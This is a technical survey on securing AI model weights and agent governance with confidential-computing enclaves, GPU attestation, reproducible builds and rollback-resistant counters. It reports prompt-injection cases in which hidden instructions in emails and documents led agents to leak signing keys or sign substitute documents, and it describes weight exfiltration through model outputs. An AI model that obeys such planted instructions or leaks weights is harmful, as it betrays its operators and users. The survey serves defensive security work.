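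For any placement, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until an enclave has to load the weights.

### What RAND's highest security levels require

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could withstand. Level SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies. SL5 should stop most of the operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. SL4 calls for confidential computing "when available", and SL5 includes everything in SL4. RAND attaches these conditions:

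- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code, which outputs the model's response and nothing else. It cannot output the weights or their key.

TDX and SEV-SNP do not meet the condition on physical attacks, because Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from their guarantees. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs failed it too. Guards and locked rooms help, but RAND lists those as separate requirements. The condition on keys rules out the two most convenient places for the key service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that it effectively requires a key service inside the enclave. A developer can meet the condition on code with today's products, but only with the careful software and build work described below.

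RAND does not expect the enclave to be enough by itself. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold if all the others fail. SL5 requires eight, along with a completely isolated network and formal verification of key hardware components. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft that attempts to turn SL5 into a usable standard. Its "Weight Enclave" is an isolated network inside a single building, not a TEE, and every machine with access to the weights runs only approved and signed code. Under the draft, each AI accelerator in this network would protect itself even from a compromised host, by keeping its keys in a secure element that the host cannot reach, controlling access to its own memory, and resisting tampering with the cores where data is unencrypted.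 Current products do not provide all of this protection. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's enclave. They advise developers to approach chip vendors now, because new hardware security features take years to develop.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory, so a confidential VM protects nothing on a GPU unless the GPU also supports confidential computing. Some accelerator designs receive encrypted weights directly and keep the key away from the CPU, which only forwards ciphertext. NVIDIA's H100 instead needs a confidential VM on the CPU, and the VM handles the weights in readable form before sending them to the GPU.

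Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works. NVIDIA publishes few details, so these researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, instrumented its open-source drivers, intercepted calls from the closed ones and compared the results with its patents. Their machine paired an H100 with AMD SEV-SNP. In outline:

1. The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A firewall then blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region of its memory.
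2. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions.
3. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and configuration with a key that traces back to an identity fused into the chip. A verifier in the VM checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU accept work.
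4. To move data to the GPU, the VM encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer, a piece of memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Each transfer uses a new counter value, so replaying an old one fails.

The VM sees the weights and controls the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the VM gets both. The owner's key service therefore has to check the VM and the GPU together. In EnclaveX, a kernel module inside the VM requests the GPU's attestation report and sends it to the key service with the VM's own report. Because the GPU's report travels through the VM, anyone who can forge the VM's attestation can also misrepresent the GPU.

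Schambach and colleagues tested this joint check only in part. Intel's verification library could not validate signatures from their pre-production Intel hardware, so they skipped that step. Their verifier also skipped GPU measurements that it did not recognise. The experiment shows that the parts work together, but not that the system would reject a forged report.

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left their headers and queue pointers readable. A malicious host could see which commands were active, and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The duration of larger transfers could reveal their size. The researchers also read all the control registers and found that 1,042 fields, most of them undocumented, still returned values to the host. None of this exposes weights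 directly. The weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, whose relevant parts are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the keys that encrypted transfers would need, but they could only infer that it encrypts the weights.

The H100 leaves two further gaps. First, weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, behind the firewall. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package to probe this memory, which are difficult and would probably destroy the chip. Second, in the H100's multi-GPU mode, data crosses the links between GPUs, called NVLink, unencrypted for the sake of speed, so someone with access to the links or their switches could read or change it. This second gap is a more practical concern because a large model often has to run on several GPUs.

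Gu and colleagues expected NVLink encryption to arrive with Blackwell, which would protect data moving between GPUs. It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its memory chips. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* calls workloads on both the H100's generation and Blackwell "memory-encrypted", but the H100 holds weights in plaintext, so the phrase is weak evidence about Blackwell's memory. Blackwell was also due to let the GPU read a VM's protected memory directly, but NVIDIA's driver release 590 still used the staging buffer for both generations.

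### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for companies that want to run someone else's model on their own servers. This reverses the earlier example, because here the customer controls the hardware and the model's owner has to worry about the customer. NVIDIA divides control among several parties:

| Party | What it controls | What NVIDIA does not trust it with |
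|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Encrypted weights, contents of the VM image, rules for releasing the model key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer that owns the data | Approved users, data-handling rules, what the system logs and keeps | Readable weights and model keys |
| Platform operator | Host, firmware, VM launch, network and monitoring | Readable weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
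| Supplier of confidential-computing software | Start-up code, attestation client and measurement tools | Model keys in production, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | Gateway, prompt handling and authorisation | Readable weights and model keys |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, the verifier's policy and the key service | Running the host or the VM |

The division works only if separate parties hold the roles. If the platform operator also acts as the key-release authority, it can approve an image that copies out the weights, launch that image and give it the key.

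Key release needs a record that others can check later. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the key service to log each release or refusal with the key and request identifiers and the policy version. Operational logs must not contain prompts, responses, keys or model data.

NVIDIA lists several threats that the architecture does not cover, including a malicious VM image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs users' data, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels, and physical attack. The platform operator can also still refuse service. A malicious VM image is the hardest of these for a customer to deal with, because the model provider controls the image and the customer's data goes into it. The customer can restrict where the VM sends traffic, but also needs a way to check the image.

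NVIDIA also has a version for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across servers. It places each group of containers in a small confidential VM. NVIDIA says administrative debugging tools cannot expose a workload's contents. Schambach and colleagues warn that, at least in the usual set-up, a Kubernetes administrator can open a command shell inside a confidential VM and act as its most privileged user. These claims can both be true, because NVIDIA's version includes policies that restrict what the host may ask of the VM. Whether an administrator can open a shell there depends on whether those policies block the command.

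EnclaveX guards against an administrator inside the VM by releasing keys to one measured application instead of the whole VM, and by disabling memory dumps in the VM's kernel. In the paper's performance tests, the application had no memory encryption beyond the VM's own, so its protection from that administrator depended on the kernel, not the processor.

### Flaws in the loader

Even if the processor, the GPU and their firmware all work as specified, an attacker can look for mistakes in the software that legitimately decrypts the weights. A confidential VM contains a lot of this software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) notes that TDX users have to trust a whole guest operating system and its services, whereas the older SGX needed only a minimal one.

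The host carries all the enclave's traffic, so it has many chances to exploit bugs in the enclave's software. It can send malformed replies to the network software or a malformed file to the code that reads model parameters. If a bug in either lets an attacker run code inside the enclave, the attacker can read the weights.

To keep the image small, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries the loader needs, and auditing those libraries. They also recommend limiting which outside services the enclave may contact. The key service should refuse any enclave in debug mode.

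Code signing has a similar limit on the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine individually authorised operations into a sequence that extracts data. One answer they suggest is to run only larger units of GPU code that someone has checked as a whole.

### Proving that the image matches its source

An audit of the source code gives little assurance if the running program was built from different code. An attacker who controls the build machine can add a few lines that send the weights out, and the enclave will then produce a valid attestation for a program that nobody reviewed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk whose speakers showed that the build tools for an enclave had been downloaded over an unencrypted web connection, where anyone on the network path could have replaced them. Even without an intruder, a party that alone controls the build could tamper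 with the program.

With a reproducible build, the same inputs always give the same output, so the parties can check one another:

1. They agree on an exact version of the source code, the compiler and every library.
2. One party builds the enclave image and publishes it. It does not matter which.
3. The other parties build the image on their own machines, compare the result with the published one byte for byte, and discard their own copies.
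4. If the images match, the model's owner adds the measurement to the key-release policy. Users can insist on the same measurement before they send any data.

A typical build compiles the program, puts it into a container image, and packages that as an enclave image. Every stage must be reproducible. Even if the compiler gives identical results every time, the final measurements will differ if the container tool downloads a newer version of a library. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention Bazel, a build system that can produce reproducible images for Google's confidential VMs.

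A match shows that the image came from the agreed source, but the source may still contain a bug or a well-hidden back door. A match also does not expose a compromised tool that everyone shares, such as a compiler, because all the parties would build the same malicious image. They therefore need to vet their tools as well.

Where a reproducible build is impractical, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or adopting an image that a third party has built and vouched for. Binary analysis depends on the analyst's skill, and using a third party adds another organisation to trust. By default, NVIDIA expects the parties to agree only on signed files, measured builds and a release policy. It treats source review and reproducible builds as extras that high-assurance deployments may need. For a user who sends patient records to a model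 provider's image, source review and reproducible builds are the main protection against the provider.

### Old images that can still obtain keys

Suppose the company finds a serious bug in version 1 of its loader and deploys version 2. If the key-release policy still lists version 1, an attacker who controls the host can start the old image. That image is genuine, so it will attest correctly and the key service will send it the DEK. The attacker can then use the known bug to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

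The remedy is to remove the old measurement from the policy as soon as its replacement works. NVIDIA requires rules for the expiry and revocation of approved measurements, which helps when nobody remembers to remove one. If a policy accepts any image with the company's signature, the key service also has to enforce a minimum version, because the signature on version 1 stays valid. Removing a measurement only blocks future key requests, and an enclave that already has the key keeps it until someone shuts the enclave down. The policy also has to be current, because an attacker who can restore an older copy can make version 1 acceptable again.

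### Weights that leak through the model's answers

An enclave has to release the model's outputs, which carry information about the weights. An attacker with ordinary access can send many queries and train an imitation model on the replies (distillation), or try to recover some of the parameters. An attacker who has compromised the loader could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking output.

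RAND recommends limiting and monitoring the model's output. Starting at security level 3 (SL3), developers should limit how fast each account can query the model. They should also look for signs of distillation across each user's sessions and across all users. SL4 adds a hardware limit on how much data can leave the protected system. RAND's example is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year.

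For one terabyte of weights, that allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token (the word fragments that language models produce), the whole system could output about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a few dozen people at once. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to normal use.

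Thiergart and colleagues' draft uses a hardware cap on output as the main barrier. Their design is meant for a laboratory that uses its model mainly for its own research, so a tight cap hinders it less than it would a public chatbot. They also suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from responses before they cross the boundary. The cap works only while the weights are much larger than the output people need. It is better at stopping someone from copying the weights than from imitating the model, which may need far less data.

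Monitoring also conflicts with keeping prompts private. If users encrypt their prompts so that only the enclave can decrypt them, the software that monitors for distillation must also run inside an enclave. It must keep a count for each user over weeks or months, and the operator must not be able to reset those counts by restoring an old copy of the disk.

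## Designs that put governance state and private keys in a second enclave

Several published designs store governance state in a second enclave, separate from the one that holds the weights. This state includes licences, policies, revocations and a monitor's counts of each user's queries over several weeks. The second enclave also holds the private key that signs approvals, so an attacker who breaks into the first enclave can request an action but cannot authorise it. Keeping the state in the same enclave as the weights would be simpler.

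### Why the signing key should not sit next to the model

When the model works as an agent, the weights enclave also runs the agent loop and a parser for every kind of file the agent's tools return. Much of its input comes from strangers, through prompts, web pages and emails. A bug that exposes the weights would also expose any signing key kept in the same enclave.

Other fields learned earlier to separate private keys from network-facing software. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post, proposes a design for a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the keys of websites and devices. It cites Heartbleed, a bug that let network attackers read private keys from a server's memory, and the early cryptocurrency exchanges, whose internet-connected wallets would sign any request that reached them. Many of the big thefts of that period resulted from this,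 and the exchanges that survived put a boundary between the wallet and the network.

Text that an AI agent reads can cause it to misuse its tools and leak a key, even if its software has no memory bugs. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes how an instruction hidden in an email made the agent framework OpenClaw leak private keys in under five minutes.

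The split also makes attestation easier to manage. Model-serving software changes often, and each change produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve. A small signing program can stay the same for much longer, so the list of measurements allowed to use the key stays short.

The drawback is that the two enclaves have to communicate through the host. Forough and colleagues point out that the security of components in separate enclaves depends not only on each enclave's isolation but also on the components checking each other's attestation, authenticating messages and rejecting stale ones.

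### Four places to draw the boundary

The model server and the signing program can run as separate processes in one VM, where the guest kernel keeps them apart with ordinary process isolation. This adds almost no overhead, but anyone who takes over the kernel controls both programs.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version built on AMD SEV-SNP. It runs each party's code in a sandbox as WebAssembly, an instruction format whose programs can use only the memory and functions that the runtime grants them. For matrix arithmetic, the sandbox and the confidential VM together added 6.18 percent to the running time. Database inserts and lookups took about twice as long, and nearly all of the slowdown came from the sandbox. A policy engine looks up scattered records, so its slowdown should be closer to the database's. Thijsman and colleagues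 suggest considering hardware virtualisation where the security requirements are higher.

SEV-SNP can divide a VM into virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), each with its own permissions for every memory page. A small monitor runs at the most privileged level, and the ordinary operating system runs below it. *Airlock* (2026) describes two such systems. Hecate runs an unmodified guest under a trusted hypervisor inside the VM and can enforce network firewalls. VeriSMo is a verified security module that checks code and manages secrets. Intel's counterpart, TD partitioning, lets a trust domain run nested VMs under a trusted manager. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, an agent platform that also uses nested confidential execution to isolate agents, models and user data.

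This boundary protects the monitor from the model server, but the monitor can still read the server's memory. That is a problem if a regulator, rather than the model's owner, wrote the monitor, because the regulator's code could copy the weights.

One design runs two confidential VMs on the same host. Neither VM can read the other, and a verifier can check them separately. *Airlock* puts the agent in one VM and its supervisor in the other, and connects them with confidential virtual devices. Taking over the agent then doesn't give an attacker access to the policy and audit records. The VMs still share a processor, its firmware and an operator.

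**Separate machines or a hardware security module.** A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds private keys and signs on request without releasing them. It protects keys well but usually receives no information about why a signature is requested, so the policy check has to run elsewhere.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also moves the policy check to its own machine. In its example of a self-driving car, the AI system sends commands to a controller, which alone is connected to the steering and brakes. The controller replaces any command that breaks the rules with a safe one. Officials sign the rules on a terminal that stays offline and switched off between uses, and the design can require any M of N officials to sign. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks.

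| Boundary | What defeats it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processes in one VM | A flaw in the guest kernel or the sandbox | Little for processes; up to about double the running time in 2cVM's database tests |
| Privilege levels in one VM | A flaw in the monitor | The monitor's author must be trusted with the weights |
| Two VMs on one host | A flaw in the processor or its firmware | An encrypted channel and a second image to maintain |
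| Separate machine or HSM | A flaw in that device, or misuse of its right to sign | More hardware and a network delay |

For most operators, using two VMs plus an HSM for the long-lived key seems sensible. The VMs separate the model from the policy, and with the key in an HSM, an attacker who breaks into the governance enclave can use the key only until someone revokes the enclave's access to it.

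### One request, from proposal to action

Suppose the company from the earlier examples runs an agent that pays suppliers. Policy version 12 allows payments of up to $5,000 to listed suppliers. The agent has $10,000 left to spend this month, and the last approval was number 871. The agent now tries to pay a supplier $4,000.

1. When the two enclaves start, each checks the other's attestation report. They then open an encrypted connection with the public keys that the reports vouch for.
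2. The weights enclave sends the exact payment order, along with any evidence for it, such as an invoice that the supplier has signed.
3. The governance enclave confirms that the request came over the attested connection, that the sender's measurement is still on the approved list, and that the request is not a repeat.
4. It confirms that version 12 is the current policy, that the policy allows this payment, and that $4,000 is within the budget.
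5. It stores the new state: $6,000 left, counter at 872.
6. It signs an approval and returns it. If any check fails, it refuses and records the refusal.
7. The executor, the program that can actually move money, verifies the signature and makes the payment.

With ‖ again meaning that the parts are joined, the approval is

Sign(K, H(payment order) ‖ executor ‖ policy version ‖ counter ‖ expiry time)

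where K is the governance enclave's private key and H is a hash. The hash ties the approval to one exact order, so the agent cannot change the payee afterwards. The executor's name prevents someone from presenting the approval elsewhere, and the counter prevents a second use.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters. If the enclave signed first and crashed before storing, it would restart with $10,000 in the budget and a $4,000 approval already in circulation. When it stores first, a crash before signing wastes $4,000 of budget, which someone can restore by hand.

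The executor must also be the only way to move the money. If the agent holds a password for the bank's website, it can bypass the executor. Sambrook and Sovio warn of a similar bypass in their own system, where standard programming tools can access the key hardware directly and skip every check, so the agent and those tools must never share a key.

The governance enclave is weakest at step 2 because it has only the information others give it. *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises*, a sequel to the earlier post, describes a certificate authority with one enclave that evaluates requests and another that signs. The signer repeats every check it can, such as verifying that a smart card's maker vouches for the card's key. But it relies on the first enclave to check whether an applicant controls a web domain, and the post concedes that a break-in there could produce false certificates. Similarly,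 the governance enclave can verify a signed invoice but not the payment agent's statement that a manager asked for the payment.

The certificate authority also produces a fresh attestation report for every signature. On SEV-SNP and TDX, the launch measurement stays the same after a break-in, so the post overstates the benefit when it says that fresh reports close the gap between a machine that looked right at start-up and one that looks right when it acts. Thijsman and colleagues measured about 4.4 milliseconds per report on an AMD server. The interface handled one request at a time, which limits a VM to roughly 227 reports a second.

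### Working systems and proposals

Nobody has published a complete system that keeps an AI model's weights in one enclave and all its governance state in another, with measurements of the whole system. Some designs include large parts of one. Sambrook and Sovio's keystores and 2cVM are prototypes with published measurements. The split certificate authority runs in preproduction on Amazon's cloud and on Google's, where it uses SEV-SNP and TDX. It is the closest match to the two-enclave pattern, but it issues certificates and runs no AI model. Two other designs are proposals: the enforcement architecture in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) and the licensing scheme in *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026).

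| Design | Who or what holds the signing key | Where the policy check runs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | An HSM, or a key service that unlocks the key only for the attested signer | In both enclaves | Preproduction |
| Hardware keystores | An HSM or a security chip | In ordinary software on the host | Built and measured |
| 2cVM | The VM, which signs its own rules | In the same VM as the workloads | Built and measured |
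| EHV | External HSMs, for policies | In an enclave, on every word fragment the model produces | Proposal; small model check only |
| Compute licences | A regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives | On the AI chip | Proposal |

Sambrook and Sovio's experiment is the best evidence that hiding the key is not enough. They gave three language models signing tasks and planted hostile instructions in the documents the models read. When the key was in hardware and all other checks were off, the models signed a substitute document in 22.2 percent of 72 trials. In a separate test with the key in an ordinary file, attackers obtained it in 22.2 percent of 36 trials. Across all 144 trials, the attacks succeeded 18.1 percent of the time without the full system and never with it.

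A hash check stopped the substitutions. Before the agent reads anything, its operator registers a hash of the document to be signed, and the system refuses to sign anything else. This works only if the document already exists, so if the agent has to write it, the system asks a person. A second language model also checks whether each request fits the user's instructions, but when the attacker gave the substitute a plausible name, "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" instead of "contract.txt", the model approved it in all 60 trials.

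The zero does not show how often a busy person would approve a bad request. In the attack tests, requests for human approval timed out, which counted as a refusal, and in the harmless tests the software approved them automatically. Sambrook and Sovio also assume an honest operating system. Their checks run on the host, so a malicious cloud administrator could switch them off and request signatures directly from the hardware. Putting the checks in a governance enclave would address that.

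Signing took about 10 milliseconds with a software stand-in for the hardware and 350 milliseconds with a real security chip. With the language-model check, it took over a second. This is fast enough for approving a contract but too slow for approving every step of a fast agent.

Chandra and colleagues avoid the delay by approving work in advance. Their licence lists a model, a compute budget, a time window and a policy. The chip checks the licence locally and halts when the budget or the time runs out. They insist that nothing during inference should depend on reaching the governance layer, so an outage there doesn't stop the model. This makes revocation slower, because a model with a day-long licence can keep running for most of a day after the authority decides to stop it. They also observe that whoever holds the signing key is the governance authority. Two enclaves achieve little if one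 administrator decides which software may run in both.

EHV checks every token in an enclave. The model runs on an ordinary GPU and sends the enclave its scores for the possible next tokens, and the enclave rules out any token that would lead to a forbidden action. The design therefore protects the policy but not the weights. The keys that sign policies stay in HSMs outside the enclave, so an attacker inside the enclave cannot issue a policy that other enclaves would accept.

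Sharma also says that a breach of this enclave would stop all actions and could not suppress the audit trail. This is too optimistic, because an attacker running code in the enclave could skip the filter and sign false audit records, which the enclave also signs. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma acknowledges that the enclave combines too many functions and suggests dividing it in future.

The certificate authority's policy rules are compiled into its signer, so the measurement covers them and nobody can swap the policy file. But every policy change then creates a new program with a new measurement, and the key's custodian has to approve the new one and drop the old. The post also describes a trap in Cedar, the language used for the authority's rules. Cedar skips any rule that tries to read a missing field, and does so without warning. If a rule forbids payments to suppliers marked as sanctioned,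 but one supplier's record lacks that field, a more general rule may allow the payment. The authority's build tools reject any rule that could fail this way.

### When the host restores an old policy file

The disk rollback that restores a customer's used requests can also restore an old policy. Suppose version 11 of the payment policy allowed payments of up to $50,000, and the company cut the limit after a fraud. An administrator at the cloud provider restores a copy of the governance enclave's disk made before the change and restarts the VM. Attestation succeeds and the old policy's signature is valid, so the enclave approves a $40,000 payment that the new limit forbids.

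Wang and colleagues' procedure for updating rules has the same weakness, since it checks a rule file's signature but not its age. The host can also start two VMs from the same disk. Each starts with $10,000 to spend, so together they can approve $20,000.

One response is to keep all state in memory, as the 2cVM prototype does. It locks its rules once and loses both rules and data at shutdown. This leaves no old file to restore, but a restart clears the lock and would reset any counter to zero, which may help an attacker even more. Governance state that has to survive a restart needs a reference point that the host cannot roll back.

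**A hardware counter** can only increase. The enclave increases it with every change and writes the new value into the state file. After a restart, the enclave compares the two and rejects a file with a lower number. The counter has to be in a physical chip that the enclave recognises by its key. If the host runs the counter in software, it can restore an old counter value along with the old disk. If the enclave accepts any chip, the host can substitute a new one and advance it to the number in the old file. Security chips are slow, as the 350-millisecond signatures suggest, and repeated writing wears out their memory. A crash between increasing the counter and writing the file also leaves the numbers different. The enclave can't distinguish that from an attack, so a person has to resolve it.

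**A replicated counter** uses enclaves on other machines as the reference for the latest value. With n replicas, the enclave writes each new value to w of them and, after a restart, reads from r of them. If w + r > n, the two groups overlap, so at least one replica it reads from has the latest value. With three replicas, writing to two and reading from two is enough. A replica that restarts loses its memory and must not answer until it has caught up from the others. An operator who controls all three can erase the counter by restarting them together, so the replicas should belong to different organisations. This design needs extra machines and adds a network round trip before each signature, and approvals stop if two replicas are down.

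Both kinds of counter need fewer updates if the enclave reserves budget in blocks. It can record $1,000 as spent and then approve small payments from that amount without updating the counter again. If the enclave crashes, the unused part of the block is lost.

**An outside log** can publicly record which state is the latest. The certificate authority writes each certificate to a log before releasing it, and independent witnesses co-sign the log so that the operator cannot show different versions to different people. A governance enclave could likewise log a hash of its state and look up the latest entry when it restarts. At that point it also has to send the witnesses a new random number and receive it back, signed, with the current entry. Otherwise the host, which controls the network, could deliver an old log with valid signatures. The log adds a delay, has to be reachable, and reveals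 how often the system acts.

Executors can help detect rollbacks, with little overhead, by storing the highest counter they have accepted. After a rollback to 700, an executor that has already accepted approval 871 would reject approval 701. An attacker could get past this check by first requesting 171 trivial approvals, so it is useful for detection but not a full defence.

EHV instead limits how long an outdated policy can stay in use. The enclave has to confirm the policy every 60 seconds and blocks all actions if it can't. Sharma calculates that an update could wait 59 seconds, during which a system taking 500,000 actions an hour would take about 8,194 under the old policy. Anyone who can cut the network can also stop the whole system, which Sharma accepts for the sake of safety. The design orders policy updates without clocks, but the 60-second limit still needs a clock. As with expiring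 licences, the enclave may not detect time that passes while the host has it paused.

### What each compromise gives an attacker

The table assumes that the governance enclave has one of these defences against rollback and that the executor accepts only signed actions.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What the split still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text the model reads | Get the model to propose bad actions that the policy allows | Actions outside the policy or the budget |
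| Code in the weights enclave | Copy the weights, invent evidence, use up the budget | Signing approvals, changing the policy, refilling the budget |
| Code in the governance enclave | Approve any action | Reading the weights, unless this enclave also releases their key |
| Software on the host | Stop either enclave, delay messages, offer old disks | Forged approvals, and use of the old disks |
| The key that signs policies | Issue a valid policy that allows anything | Reading the weights |
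| The executor | Act without approval | Producing an approval for the action afterwards |
| The root of trust of a shared processor | Read or imitate both enclaves | Copying a key out of a separate HSM, though not requesting signatures from it |

In the first two rows, the attacker doesn't need to break the governance enclave, because it will sign a harmful request that the policy allows. In Sharma's medical example, a policy sets the highest permitted dose of a cancer drug, and the agent proposes a lower dose that is dangerous in combination with another drug the patient takes. The enclave approves the dose and records it as compliant. Chandra and colleagues likewise say that hardware can attest which model ran and how much compute it used, but that deciding whether the result did harm takes an audit or something like a court.

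The split limits the loss here. An attacker who controls the payment agent completely can spend at most $10,000, only on listed suppliers and in payments of $5,000 or less. The protection therefore depends on the limits in the policy, and a company that sets a generous budget to avoid interruptions loses most of that protection.

### Two enclaves on one processor

The last row of the table lists the most serious risk. Two enclaves on one server depend on the same chip, firmware and vendor keys. A second VM on that server protects the signing key from a bug in the inference software, but if the root of trust fails, both enclaves fail.

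Using two different platforms seems to solve this. Suppose for illustration that an attacker has a probability p = 0.02, or one in 50, of breaking a given platform within a year. If the company runs one governance enclave on Intel and another on AMD, and the executor requires a signature from each, the attacker has to break both. If the failures are independent, the probability of breaking both within a year is p² = 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

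This holds only if every approval needs both signatures. If the company instead puts the weights on one platform and the governance state on the other, a single break exposes less, but the probability that at least one platform is broken is 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.0396, nearly double that for a single platform.

There are good reasons to doubt independence as well. Both enclaves probably run the same governance program, with the same bugs. One operator may have physical access to both machines, and neither Intel nor AMD promises to stop physical attacks. The same person may approve the measurements for both. And attackers who have the skill and money to break one platform are more likely than average to be able to break the other. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both fail is

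p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.02 and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 0.0024, which is about six times the figure under independence but still much lower than 0.02. To keep the correlation low, the company would need different operators and separately written programs, which cost more than a second server.

Requiring both signatures also means that either platform can stop the system. If each is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, each is down for about 8.8 hours a year and the system for about 17.5. Adding a third platform and accepting any two of three signatures would cut the system's downtime to under two minutes a year, but the chance of a break would rise to 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0012, three times that of the two-platform design. These figures again assume independence, and the company would have to find a third platform that doesn't share the weaknesses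 of the first two.

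## What formal analysis has proved and disproved

The designs described so far assume that TDX and SEV-SNP isolate a VM as specified, and that a valid attestation report leads to a safe connection. Researchers have used formal analysis to check both assumptions. The results for isolation are mostly favourable, although the analyses leave out a good deal. Work on the second assumption found that a client can verify a genuine enclave and still send its secrets to a machine it never meant to use.

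### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof about an enclave starts with a model, a mathematical description of the hardware or protocol. Researchers specify what the attacker can do, such as controlling the hypervisor or rewriting network traffic, and a property that should hold regardless, such as "no other VM can read this page". A program then searches for a sequence of events that violates the property. If the search covers every case and finds none, the property holds for the model.

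Most proofs about enclaves show that the specified design would stop an attack if the hardware and firmware followed it. A bug in the PSP's firmware or a fault in the chip's circuits can still let the attack through. To rule out such flaws, researchers would have to model the code or circuits themselves, which is much more work.

### AMD's SEV

Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, published a design proof for SEV in June 2026. They wrote the model in Rosette, a programming language that can run a program on unknown values. Rosette passes the resulting conditions to Z3, a solver that either finds values that satisfy them or shows that none exist. About 1,100 lines of code describe the commands the hypervisor sends to the PSP and the tables that record page ownership, encryption keys and each VM's lifecycle stage. In the model, the attacker can start, pause and stop VMs and run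 any instructions on the host.

One of the checks assigns a memory page to VM number 42, then uses Z3 to search for another VM number and any page address that would also pass the ownership test. Z3 finds none, so the check passes.

| Property | Checks | Example | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 14 | One VM's key does not open another VM's memory | All pass | 20.5 seconds |
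| Integrity | 7 | A VM cannot return to an earlier stage of its life | All pass | 12.5 seconds |
| Availability, for the host | 1 | The hypervisor always regains control | Passes | 3.7 seconds for both availability checks |
| Availability, for the VM | 1 | A VM that is ready to run eventually runs | Fails | |

The one failure is no surprise, since AMD does not promise availability.

The passes are harder to interpret. Weerasena and colleagues define confidentiality broadly to mean that an attacker who watches two VMs from outside cannot tell which secrets each one is computing on. The 14 checks are narrower, and the paper gives only an "intuitive justification" that the full set covers everything. There is at least one gap, because none of the checks tests for the leak on processors without ciphertext hiding, which violates the broad definition.

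The researchers also began by modeling the original SEV, then added features from the later versions. One check requires attestation to happen before a VM starts running. This check reflects the older procedure, because an SEV-SNP VM requests its attestation report after it has started.

The proof's most important assumption is that "a trusted cloud provider" has already set up the platform correctly. Weerasena and colleagues justify this by saying that set-up is rare and privileged. But the provider is the party that confidential computing is mainly meant to guard against, and *Mior* (2026), a software attack, works by leaving SEV-SNP's memory protections uninitialised during set-up. The model also gives each page a version number that can only increase, which real memory encryption lacks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a device that discards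 writes to memory. The proof is good evidence that AMD's rules for page ownership and VM launch are consistent, but not that a given server enforces them.

### Intel's TDX

In their survey of earlier work, Weerasena and colleagues report that researchers have applied similar property checks to the life cycle of a TDX trust domain. For the code of the TDX module and its loaders, they cite a Google security review that examined 81 possible attack routes and confirmed 10 flaws. A review can find bugs in real code, which a design proof can't, but it can't show that none remain.

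Other researchers have modelled TDX attestation in ProVerif, a tool for analysing protocols. ProVerif treats the cryptography as perfect and lets the attacker read, drop, alter and repeat any message on the network. In a talk on a 2023 analysis, Sardar (2024) gave results for four properties: integrity, freshness, confidentiality and authentication. If the verifier trusts only the components that Intel lists as the trusted computing base, all four fail. With a revised list that the researchers proposed, the first three hold but authentication still fails, so the verifier can rely on the report's contents but cannot be sure which server it is dealing with.

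### How a client reaches the wrong machine

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, normally lets a client verify which server it has reached. In the opening handshake, the two sides agree on a shared secret. The server then presents a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that a key belongs to a particular name, and signs the handshake with that key. Attested TLS adds an attestation report. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) classifies the designs by whether the report comes before, during or after the handshake.

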